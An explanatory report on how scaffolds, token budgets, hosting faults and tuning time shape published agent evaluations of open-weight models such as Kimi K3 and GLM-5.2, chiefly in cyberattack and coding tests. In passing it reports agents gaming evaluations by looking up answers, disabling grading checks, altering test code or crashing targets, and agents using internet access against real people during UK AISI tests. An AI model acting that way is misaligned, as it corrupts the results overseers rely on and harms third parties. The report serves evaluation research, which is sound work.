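# Elicitation effort and scaffolding in third-party evaluations of open-weight AI agents

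## What a published score measures, and why a low one matters more for open weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The parameters, or weights, are billions or trillions of numbers that an algorithm adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. They hold much of what the model has learned, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, keep the weights on private servers and offer access only through an app or a programming interface. The leading open-weight models of 2026 include DeepSeek's V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, all from Chinese companies.

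Government institutes and independent groups test open-weight models as agents. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, in which it calls a tool such as a command line, reads the result, and chooses its next step, until it finishes or something stops it. Hamin and Edelman, writing in late 2025 for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave debugging software and finding security vulnerabilities as typical tasks. The headline result is often a single number, the share of tasks the agent solved, which depends on much more than the model.

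### One bug, two setups

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule). Its tasks are real problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects, including the web framework Django. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the agent receives a project's code and one report, and has to fix the fault "the same way a human developer would". Automatic tests then check the changed code.

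Suppose a user has reported that a web form crashes when someone leaves the date blank. A tester downloads an open-weight model, loads it onto a server and asks it to fix the bug. The model produces only text, so a separate program, called a scaffold or harness, has to send it the report, offer it tools, run the commands it writes and remove parts of the record when it grows too long. In ReAct, the simplest common scaffold, a single model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The tester also sets a token budget, which limits how many tokens, or word pieces, the model may read and write in one attempt.

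In the poor setup, a scaffold error cuts off the end of the report, where the user mentioned the blank date. The model guesses at the cause, edits the wrong file and submits its answer without running anything. It scores zero with most of its budget unused. In the good setup, the whole report arrives, the instructions describe the editing tool correctly, and the scaffold shows the model how many tokens remain and reminds it to check its work. The model reproduces the crash and finds the faulty line. Its first repair breaks something else, so it reads the error message and tries again, and the second repair passes.

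Both runs used the same file of weights, and the faults in the first are ordinary. METR (2024), a US non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own, published guidelines for testers that list truncated instructions and unchecked submissions among failures unrelated to a model's underlying ability. Elicitation is the work of bringing out the best performance a model is capable of, which in this example means getting from the first setup to the second. Under-elicitation means stopping short of that, so that the test misses part of the model's capability. To find out whether a model was under-elicited, a tester reads the trajectory, the full record of one attempt. In the example, the trajectory would show the missing lines almost at once, while the score doesn't show them at all.

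Such differences remain even when scores are averaged over hundreds of bugs. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold alone makes a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's closed GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', and thinks its prompt, scaffolding and token budget are the likely reasons.

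### Who tests, and who uses the results

CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency. Its mandate is to run unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, compare American and "adversary" systems, and assess the state of international competition. NIST now lists it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its 2026 reports on open models came out under the older name. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked what frontier models can do in cyberattacks since 2023.

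Outside government, METR estimates a "time horizon" for each model, the length of software task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models from that summer matched frontier models from late 2024. Private testers also evaluate open models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers three sets of tasks, from bounded technical puzzles to open-ended searches for vulnerabilities in real targets.

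A score that is too low can mislead both network defenders and buyers. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. If an open model's score is too low, a security team may conclude that it has longer to prepare than it does. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* names procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports, and NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support AI evaluation in federal procurement. A purchasing office that relies on such a score may pass over a useful model.

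### Success, failure and the lower bound

A success is stronger evidence about an agent's capability than a failure. An agent that completes a task without cheating has the capability, at least under the conditions of the test. A failure shows only that this model did not complete the task in this setup, and it might have succeeded with another scaffold, a larger budget or one more attempt.

Let p(m, s) be the chance that model *m* solves a task under setup *s*, which includes the server, prompt, scaffold, budget and any retraining. For judging danger, the model's capability is the largest value of p(m, s) over every setup that somebody could plausibly build. A tester measures only one setup or a handful, so apart from luck in the sampling, the result is a lower bound on that capability. The difference between the two is the headroom.

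In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported ten attempts by the model at a simulated attack on a corporate network, a 32-step chain that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, the model reached step 17. It completed the whole chain once, and from that single run the two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended networks when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The nine incomplete attempts are evidence of how reliable the model is, but they don't change the finding that it can complete the attack.

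The institutes could also easily have missed that success. If the true success rate was one in ten, ten independent attempts would all fail about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), and the institutes would have had only the average to report. Zeros in other evaluations call for the same caution. Irregular recorded a verified solve by Kimi K3 on its suite of multi-stage attack scenarios, the first by any open-weight model it had tested. GLM-5.2 had often got through reconnaissance or an early stage of exploitation on that suite but had solved nothing. The solve shows that Kimi K3 can do at least one such task, but GLM-5.2's zero doesn't show how it would have done with more help.

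Failures are informative, especially once someone has investigated their causes. METR's guidelines separate "spurious" failures, which a bug fix or a small amount of training would remove, from "real" ones with no obvious remedy, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. A third group is trade-offs, where a fix that helps on one kind of task may hurt on another. METR recommends that testers repair the spurious failures, or even count those runs as successes, and let the real ones stand after an honest attempt to fix them. It also treats a low success rate on relatively easy tasks as a sign that the elicitation has gone wrong. These rules are sensible, but METR called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall into such groups. Sorting failures can also be hard in practice. UK AISI points out that when a model stalls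 partway through a simulated attack, testers cannot tell from the trajectory alone whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

The bound usually holds, but a score can also be too high. Agents sometimes cheat, and Hamin and Edelman's search of CAISI's old logs found models looking up answers online and disabling grading checks. On an internal benchmark about exploiting known vulnerabilities, the model succeeded by crashing the target server instead in at least 4.8% of the logs. On the other benchmarks they listed, each kind of cheating appeared in 0.3% of logs or less. A model may also have seen the tasks in training, which is why testers value held-out benchmarks, whose tasks are unpublished. Elicitation can also inflate a score if the tester tunes the setup on the same tasks that produce the final result.

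### Why the error weighs more once the weights are public

Closed models can also be more capable than their scores suggest, and millions of users look for those extra capabilities. METR's guidelines point out that, for any widely deployed model, it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve. But if a test understated a closed model, the company running it can still watch for misuse, ban accounts, tighten safeguards or withdraw the model. UK AISI observes that these options are permanently lost once the weights are released, because copies circulate and run on private machines that nobody monitors. A developer who then discovers that a test understated an open model can no longer change who has it.

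The original score also becomes less reliable over time. A test report describes a few weeks of work with the tools available then, while the weights stay available for years. Anyone may later write a better scaffold for the model, give it a larger budget, or retrain it. METR gives the possibility of retraining as a reason to measure more than the model exactly as it stands. In the notation above, the set of possible setups is wider for an open model from the first day because it includes altered weights, and it keeps growing after testing ends.

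An open-weight model in use may lack the safeguards it had when it was tested. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but UK AISI says that anyone who holds the weights can often easily reverse that training. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its built-in refusals in place, so it described its findings on how easily prompts alone can lead to misuse as a lower bound.

Practical constraints limit what outsiders can add. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many to run on a home computer, and even UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their cyber tests on it because of the way it was hosted. Cost is less of an obstacle with other models. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a simulated network attack of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, against roughly $85 with the closed Claude models it used for comparison. At that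 price, twenty more attempts with DeepSeek's model would cost about $24.

### The testers' side

A modest setup can still be reasonable. Testers compare dozens of models, often within weeks of release, and a comparison means little if experts spent a month on one model and an afternoon on the next. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks "hill-climbing", or adjusting the setup until the score on that particular test goes up. It considers a standard scaffold usually enough for comparing models, and recommends leading commercial agent products for finding the limit of what is possible. It adds that either choice requires engineering effort and has drawbacks for reproducibility.

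Official guidance is similar. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union and cooperate through their government institutes, published advice for third-party testers. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks testers to use the same scoring rules for every model, but lets prompts and settings vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do, since a poorly suited prompt reveals little about its abilities. It lists cost control as a separate design principle but leaves open what a tester with few resources should do first. That omission matters because no institute can put maximum effort into testing every model. Several testers acknowledge limits in their own work. METR spent roughly one workday on each DeepSeek and Qwen model, and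 UK AISI thinks its setup "likely slightly underestimates" open models.

### Where the headroom comes from

The possible gains build on one another. First, the server must run the weights correctly and the prompt must suit the model. GLM-5.2's scores on CAISI's mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower without a three-line answer format that Z.ai had recommended. A fault at this level undermines every later improvement. Next comes the scaffold, which governs what the model sees and which tools it can use. Budget and number of attempts follow, because extra tokens help only if the scaffold lets the model use them. Changes to the weights come last. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can teach a model habits that no prompt would give it and improve how it uses its existing scaffold and budget. Because of these interactions, the combined gain may not equal the sum of the separate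 gains. For example, a model that has learned through fine-tuning to check its work may gain nothing from a scaffold that reminds it to.

### What can it do, and how far behind is it?

How much the headroom matters depends on whether the question is absolute (what a model can do, such as take over a poorly defended network) or relative (how far it trails the best closed models). CAISI (2026) addressed the relative question for DeepSeek V4 Pro, estimating a lag of about eight months, and controlled scaffolding and token budgets across its benchmarks to make the comparison fair. If better setups would have raised every model's scores equally, that lag could be correct even though every score was too low. If open models had more to gain than closed ones, the estimated lag would also be too long.

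The Kimi K3 assessment answers each question. The most cyber-capable American models reached an average of 28.5 steps of the simulated attack, against 17 for Kimi K3, so UK AISI and CAISI placed it significantly below them. For someone who runs a small, badly protected network, Kimi K3's one completed attempt matters more than this comparison, and its importance doesn't depend on how the American models performed.

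## What the testers ran: scaffolds, budgets and effort in the published evaluations

UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on the simulated network. Most other tasks in published tests of open-weight agents had much smaller budgets, and testers differ widely in which settings they disclose. The table covers seven evaluations, with "not stated" for undisclosed settings and "M" for million.

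| Tester and model | Date | Scaffold | Budget per attempt | Attempts | Tuning | Limits the tester stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR: six DeepSeek and Qwen models | June 2025 | Triframe, with slight changes for each model | 2M tokens; 8M for DeepSeek's two R1 models | 8 per task | About one workday per model | Other scaffolds might do much better; unreliable API for one model |
| CAISI: Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None |
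| CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Inspect's ReAct agent | 0.5M weighted tokens (SWE-bench Verified); 1M (PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Not stated | Developer's recommended settings | SWE-bench scores tend to run low; one cyber score partly estimated |
| CAISI: GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Inspect's ReAct agent; adapted version for ExploitBench | Same as for V4 Pro; 300 messages (ExploitBench) | Not stated | Developer's recommended settings and mathematics prompt | SWE-bench scores tend to run low; no copy with refusals removed |
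| UK AISI: GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | July 2026 | Not stated | 2.5M tokens (narrow tasks); 100M (simulated networks) | 5 per narrow task; 10 on The Last Ones | No model-specific elicitation | Probably a slight underestimate; few simulated networks |
| UK AISI and CAISI: Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Not stated | 100M tokens (The Last Ones); not stated for ExploitBench | 10 on The Last Ones | Not stated | Hosting allowed only selected tests |
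| Irregular: Kimi K3 | 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None |

### CAISI's fixed setup

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with the ReAct agent included in Inspect, an open-source framework for AI evaluations created by UK AISI. It gave every model the same budgets, measured in weighted tokens, which count output in full and input at a fraction. CAISI's budget of 1 million weighted tokens is therefore not directly comparable to the 2.5 million tokens that UK AISI allows on its narrow tasks.

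PortBench is CAISI's own software engineering test. The agent has to rewrite a working command-line tool in another programming language, and its score is the percentage of hidden tests that the new version passes. CAISI reported 41.7% for GLM-5.2 and 43.8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI keeps the tasks private, which guards against memorised answers but also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test with a better scaffold or a larger budget. It also doesn't explain whether the "maximum" percentage of tests passed that it reports is the best of several attempts or the best point within one attempt.

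CTF-Archive-Diamond tests hacking skill with 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, which CAISI took from a training platform that Arizona State University developed. In each challenge, the contestant attacks a deliberately vulnerable program to obtain a hidden piece of text, the flag, which proves that the attack worked. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% on the same benchmark is partly a prediction. CAISI ran the model on a subset of the challenges and estimated its results on the rest using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method assigns each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ)). Other models' results are used to estimate how hard each challenge is, so a model's results on the subset are enough to estimate its score on all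 285. This is a reasonable way to save computing time if the same challenges are hard for different models. It works less well if a model has unusual strengths, or if a scaffold fault made it fail a particular kind of challenge.

CAISI does not state how many times each model tried each task, but its error margins suggest it was probably once. If an agent tries *n* tasks once each and solves a share *p*, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). This formula gives 2.0 percentage points for GLM-5.2's 75.3% on the 489 problems of SWE-bench Verified and 2.9 for its 39.3% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, both of which match CAISI's margins. One attempt per task is suitable for estimating average performance, but an attacker who can retry would solve more tasks.

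CAISI's earlier report on Kimi K2 Thinking contains much less about method. Published in December 2025, it gives scores on eight benchmarks, three of which test agents. The model scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench and 40.0% on Cybench, both cyber tests, and 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified. For the method, the report refers readers to CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes that evaluation, which compared seven models on 19 benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is the only one of the three agent tests for which CAISI also gave scores in its 2026 reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Comparing Kimi K2 Thinking's 56.2% with V4 Pro's 74% requires looking up the older settings, since a change in budget or prompt could account for part of the difference.

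### ExploitBench

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to gain control over the program that contains it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. All were discovered after 2023. For each flaw, the agent receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can.

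The benchmark awards 16 kinds of flag for progress. Early flags are for reaching the faulty code and reproducing a crash, later ones are for reading and writing memory at will, and the highest is for arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The score is the share of available flags that the agent captures, so a model can collect a fair number without producing a dangerous exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%, but UK AISI and CAISI found that it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks. The most capable models achieved it on 20 tasks on average.

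For GLM-5.2, CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect and adapted the ReAct scaffold to match the official version closely. It allowed the model 300 messages per task and turned on AutoNudge, which apparently prompts a model to continue when it would otherwise stop. Under a message limit, unlike a token limit, a model can get more done by putting several commands in each message.

The scaffold may matter a lot at the top of this scale. Anthropic reports that its own Claude Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws across the benchmark's Baseline and Nudged versions, and that no other model did so in either version. One other model on the scoreboard succeeded on two flaws, but only with a proprietary scaffold. Kimi K3's zero may therefore partly reflect the scaffold it was given, although two out of 41 is still far below 20.

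Refusals probably did little to lower the open models' scores in these cyber tests. CAISI had the closed American models tested without their system-level safeguards (filters that a developer places around a model) but left every model's trained refusals in place. This could have disadvantaged the open models if they had refused often, but GLM-5.2 never refused on the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to check this, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's narrow tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled form), but UK AISI got past those refusals by trying again a few times.

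### Narrow tasks and The Last Ones

UK AISI tests individual hacking skills separately from whole attacks. For GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, it used 70 of the 96 tasks in its narrow suite so that it could compare the results with those of older models. It rates 18 of the 70 as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each additional expert task solved therefore raises the success rate at that level by 12.5 percentage points.

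Each model had five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. UK AISI had already used this token limit in February 2026 to estimate how quickly frontier models' cyber abilities were growing. It reports an average success rate, so the five attempts seem mainly to reduce noise in the estimate. UK AISI also ran the full suite at 50 million tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same closed models as before, which supports the comparison. It mentions this check only in a footnote and gives no figures, so readers can't tell how much the scores rose with twenty times the budget.

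UK AISI tests whole attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities that experts have arranged into a chain. The best known is "The Last Ones", a corporate network that Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts. It has about 20 machines across four subnets (separate sections of the network). The agent starts with access to the network, as if someone had stolen an employee's login, and has to complete 32 steps in sequence without human help. According to TechInformed, it has to compromise the automated system that builds and releases the company's software late in the chain, and copy data out of the network at the end.

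UK AISI gives each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens and reports the average number of steps completed. TechInformed points out that later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Kimi K3's average of 17 is therefore more than half of the steps but less than half of the work. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, keeping pace with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 up to that point and then stalling.

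The range is also easier than most real targets. Nobody defends the network during the attack, actions that would set off alarms carry no penalty, and the designers planted a route to the end. A result on The Last Ones can therefore overstate the danger to a well-defended company, yet still understate how often the model could complete the range if the scaffold was weak or the budget small. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI counted four publicly released closed models that had completed it, the best of them in six and seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI has since built harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security controls and no planted route.

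The two institutes' joint test of Kimi K3 was narrower than their usual work. They published it on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the weights. Because of the hosting restrictions, the model's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench and has a wider margin of error than the other models' ratings. That rating does not include results from The Last Ones.

UK AISI had given agents internet access in some cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. In August it reported that agents had used that access to act against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October with tighter controls on internet access. These controls are necessary, but they also remove a tool that an attacker could give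 the same model.

The next major test of an open model, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), came in December and covers three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI released in October, performed about as well on them as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's closed model from June. Neither completed the hardest of UK AISI's ranges. Faisal's short news report, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026), adds some of the settings. Both models ran in the same agent setup, with Kali Linux's hacking tools and no internet connection. UK AISI disabled the safeguards on Claude Mythos 5 and used Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, through an API.

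This newer model also affects how long the July result stays useful. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with substantially more training. About three months after the joint test, this stronger version of the tested model was already available, and its weights were public a month later.

### Tuning time at METR

METR is the only tester in the table that reported how long it spent on tuning. It spent one workday on each DeepSeek and Qwen model, less than it had spent on some earlier models, and warned that other scaffolds might bring out the models' abilities "much more effectively" than its own scaffold, Triframe. The six models it tested date from mid-2024 to May 2025, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the protocol is still one of the most fully documented.

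METR ran each model eight times on each of 131 tasks, or 1,048 runs per model. It accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to the companies hosting them. It allowed 8 million tokens per run for DeepSeek-R1 and its May 2025 update, which reason at length before they answer, and 2 million for the other four. A preliminary analysis suggested that more tokens would help little for any of the six models except Qwen2.5-72B, which METR had trouble running on a larger budget because the API was unreliable.

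METR's view that extra tokens would help little holds only for the setup it tested. A scaffold that kept an agent from giving up early or repeating the same steps could make those extra tokens useful, so the flat curves are weak evidence about the models' limits.

Cheating had almost no effect on these results. METR used another model to flag suspicious runs, scored those runs as zero, and read the most suspicious transcripts by hand. It found 38 attempts to cheat in about 6,300 runs, mostly answers written to fit the test cases or changes to the testing code, and none of the attempts earned full marks.

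METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its current procedure, which is more thorough. Staff first try a model on a small development set of tasks, where they fix spurious failures and choose a scaffold, which may be ReAct, Triframe or a commercial coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. Tuning the setup on separate tasks protects against inflated final scores. Afterwards, staff look for cheating and check whether the model had enough tokens. The process takes at least one to two weeks, much of it spent running tasks and reviewing results.

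To test an open model, METR also has to find a hosting company that runs the weights correctly and reliably and keeps no data, since some of the tasks are private. It published results for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and for Kimi K2 Thinking that November. Every model it added from then until May 2026 was closed, so METR, which has the most careful elicitation procedure among these testers, had published no results for open models released in the first months of 2026. METR says that its capacity is limited and that it does not promise complete coverage.

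### What the testers left out

Irregular disclosed the least. It ran its own copy of Kimi K3 on three suites and gave no scaffold, budget, number of attempts or success rate for any of them. It reports that the model solved "several" of the bounded puzzles in its Atomic Tasks suite and made meaningful progress on FrontierCyber, which uses real targets, but had no verified solve there. The lack of a verified solve could have come after fifty attempts per target with large budgets or after a single short attempt.

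Almost none of the published evaluations report how much time testers spent on tuning. UK AISI states that it pursued no elicitation specific to the open models, so easy gains may remain. CAISI lists the settings it took from developers but doesn't mention how long anyone spent reading trajectories or repairing the scaffold. None of the testers report how many failures came from faults in the setup and how many from the model, although METR's own guidelines recommend sorting failures in roughly this way.

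Information on budgets is better, but patchy. UK AISI plots the steps completed on The Last Ones against tokens used, and METR plotted its time horizons similarly. For V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, CAISI gave one score at one budget for each agent benchmark. It did not report how many attempts ran out of tokens, a simple count that would help to show whether a larger budget was worth trying. Neither CAISI report includes a SWE-bench Verified run that changes only the prompt, the scaffold or the budget, which would test CAISI's explanation for its low scores on that benchmark.

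These gaps in reporting make even small discrepancies hard to explain. On 8 July, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points. Fifteen days later, UK AISI and CAISI's Kimi K3 assessment put GLM-5.2 at 24% on the same benchmark. The difference may be partly due to chance, and may also come from a change in the scaffold, message limit or nudging, none of which the second report specifies. Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 is large enough to remain under either explanation, but an unexplained shift about a third that size is a reason not to read much into smaller differences between models.

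## Fitting the setup to the model: serving, prompts and tuning time

The developer of a closed model runs it on a server, and testers send requests to much the same service that paying customers use. For an open-weight model, the tester either rents computers and loads the weights onto them, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2, or pays a hosting company that has already loaded them. Most developers of open models also sell access, and their service is a good reference for comparison. However, Epoch AI warns that it often has weaker data security than third-party hosts, so testers may not want to send it private tasks.

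Hosting mistakes can make a model look less capable than it is. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosts on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and found that every model's score depended on the host. Some hosts returned errors when they were busy. Others returned empty or cut-off answers, or had a lower output limit than they advertised. One never received the setting for how long OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers in this experiment, which it avoids in its published scores, so a careful tester would see smaller differences. It also found that hosts served GLM-4.6, then a new model, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. This is a problem for institutes that want to publish within weeks of a release, when serving bugs are most common.

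### Reduced precision

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Hosts often round the weights to 8 bits or fewer to save memory, which is called quantisation. A model the size of Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and half that at 8 bits. Rounding slightly changes the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. This rarely matters in a short answer, but the risk grows with length. If rounding caused a ruinous mistake once every 100,000 tokens on average, 99% of 1,000-token answers would contain no such mistake, but only 37% of 100,000-token runs would.

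Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes checks for hosts. They include AIME 2025, a mathematics benchmark with answers of up to about 98,000 tokens, because long outputs reveal quantisation damage that short tests miss. Agents may be at least as vulnerable to this damage, since they also produce a lot of text and a wrong command early on can affect everything after it. Neither Moonshot AI's page nor CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gives a figure for the loss on agent tasks.

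CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in an 8-bit format because Z.ai apparently serves that version to its own users. This is a reasonable way to test the model as most people will use it. Someone with enough memory could still run the 16-bit version, which might do slightly better on long tasks.

### Sampling settings and chat templates

A language model produces probabilities for the next token, and the server uses them to pick one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens, and another, top-p, rules out the least likely ones. Developers recommend values for both. When users reported strange benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI traced a significant portion of them to wrong settings, and it now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 for the model's thinking mode on its own service. Testers who rely on defaults can easily make this mistake. Among four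 popular benchmarking tools that Epoch AI compared, the default temperature was 0 in one, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth.

Errors in the chat template are harder to notice. The template is a short program, supplied with the weights, that the server uses to combine the instructions, the user's messages and the tool results into the single string of text the model reads. It adds special markers to show where each turn begins and ends. If this formatting is wrong, the model still writes fluent text, and the tester may notice only a poor score.

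vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* documents one such failure in detail. vLLM is open-source software for running models on servers, and an engineer used it to run the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 on 4,000 test requests. Moonshot AI's own service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls on these requests. The engineer's server produced 218.

Most of the loss came from a missing marker that should have opened the model's turn. The template added this marker only when an option told it to. As a security precaution, vLLM dropped any option the template did not explicitly declare, including this one. Without the marker, the model tended to continue the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool. A second bug affected conversations where an earlier message had a tool call but no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and the template pasted the list's raw code into the prompt.

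The parser, the code that finds tool calls in the model's output, also had a fault. It expected each call to have an identifier such as "functions.search:2", so when the model wrote "search:2", the parser crashed and threw away an otherwise valid call. Moonshot AI's service avoided the problem by correcting old identifiers in the conversation before the model saw them.

After Moonshot AI repaired the template, the same weights produced about 1,000 valid calls. Over 300 attempts still failed, and the engineer found that the model was sometimes calling tools the current request did not offer. Moonshot AI's service prevents this with software that blocks any token that would name an unavailable tool. A score from the developer's own service therefore measures the weights and this software together. A tester who hosts the weights without the software may get a lower score, but a capable attacker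 could write a replacement for it.

### Tool calls that fail

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* applies a similar test to many hosts and publishes the results. One measure is the share of attempted tool calls in the correct format. The table gives this share for some of the hosts and serving programs that Moonshot AI tested in November 2025. SGLang, like vLLM, is open-source serving software.

| Host or software | Kimi K2, September version | Kimi K2 Thinking |
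|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| vLLM | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| SGLang | 73.1% | 95.5% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

A tester can't assume that a host that handles one model perfectly will do well with the next, even when both come from the same developer. DeepInfra made no formatting errors with the September model but failed on about one call in eight with K2 Thinking.

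The model also has to call tools at the right moments, as well as format the calls correctly. Moonshot AI tests this by comparing each host's decisions about when to call tools with those of its own service. If both call a tool on *a* requests, only the host does on *b*, and only Moonshot AI's service does on *c*, the similarity score is 2a / (2a + b + c). Groq's calls for the September model were all valid, but its similarity score was 69.5%, below the 80% that Moonshot AI considers acceptable. Because sampling is random, Moonshot AI's own service averaged only 84% in repeated runs.

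Moonshot AI competes with these hosts for customers, so it has a reason to publicise their faults. But it has released the test program and half of the requests, which lets hosts and testers check the results.

How much invalid calls lower an agent's score depends on the scaffold. Suppose 72% of calls are valid and failures are independent. If the scaffold reports each error and lets the model try again, the model needs an average of 1 / 0.72, or about 1.4, attempts per valid call, which wastes part of its budget but doesn't necessarily stop it. If the scaffold ends the run at the first invalid call, the chance of making 20 valid calls in a row is 0.72²⁰, or about one in 700.

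### Earlier reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before each tool call. On the next turn, the server can either keep that reasoning in the model's context or remove it, leaving only the calls and results. The better choice depends on how the developer trained the model.

MiniMax (2025), a Chinese developer, tested its open-weight model MiniMax-M2 with its earlier reasoning kept in the conversation and with it removed. Keeping the reasoning raised the score from 64 to 87 on Tau², a test of conversations that involve tools, and from 31.4 to 44.0 on BrowseComp, which tests web research. The improvement on SWE-bench Verified was smaller, from 67.2 to 69.4. MiniMax found that many users were dropping the reasoning by accident, because OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions programming interface had no way to send it back to the model.

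These figures come from the developer, in a post that also recommends its paid service, but the pattern across benchmarks is useful. A tester who compared the two settings only on SWE-bench Verified would see a 2.2-point difference, close to the standard error of a single run, and might conclude that the choice hardly matters.

DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, seemed to do better with its earlier reasoning removed. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* explains that the model had no built-in support for tool calls, so METR told it to write its commands in marked blocks of code. METR also removed the model's long reasoning from the record between turns. Together, the two changes improved its results on METR's development tasks. METR didn't report their separate effects, so removing the reasoning may account for only part of the gain. Still, a tester who used R1's setup for MiniMax-M2 would have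 removed the reasoning that the newer model needed.

### What a question-and-answer check can catch

CAISI took sensible precautions against these faults. For both V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, it used the developer's recommended settings, including temperature, top-p, output length and the system prompt, and it preserved the model's internal reasoning. It also tried to reproduce scores the developers had published. It did this only on GPQA-Diamond for V4 Pro but added AIME 2026 for GLM-5.2, partly to confirm that the 8-bit weights did not significantly reduce performance.

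On GPQA-Diamond, the model answers each question in a single turn. A badly wrong temperature, severe rounding or a missing marker at the start of that turn would probably lower the score. But the test can't reveal whether the server parses tool calls correctly or drops reasoning from earlier turns, because it involves no tools and no earlier turns. In Kimi K2's case, the pasted list and the parser crash both required a tool call, so a server with either bug could match the developer's GPQA-Diamond score and still fail throughout an agent benchmark.

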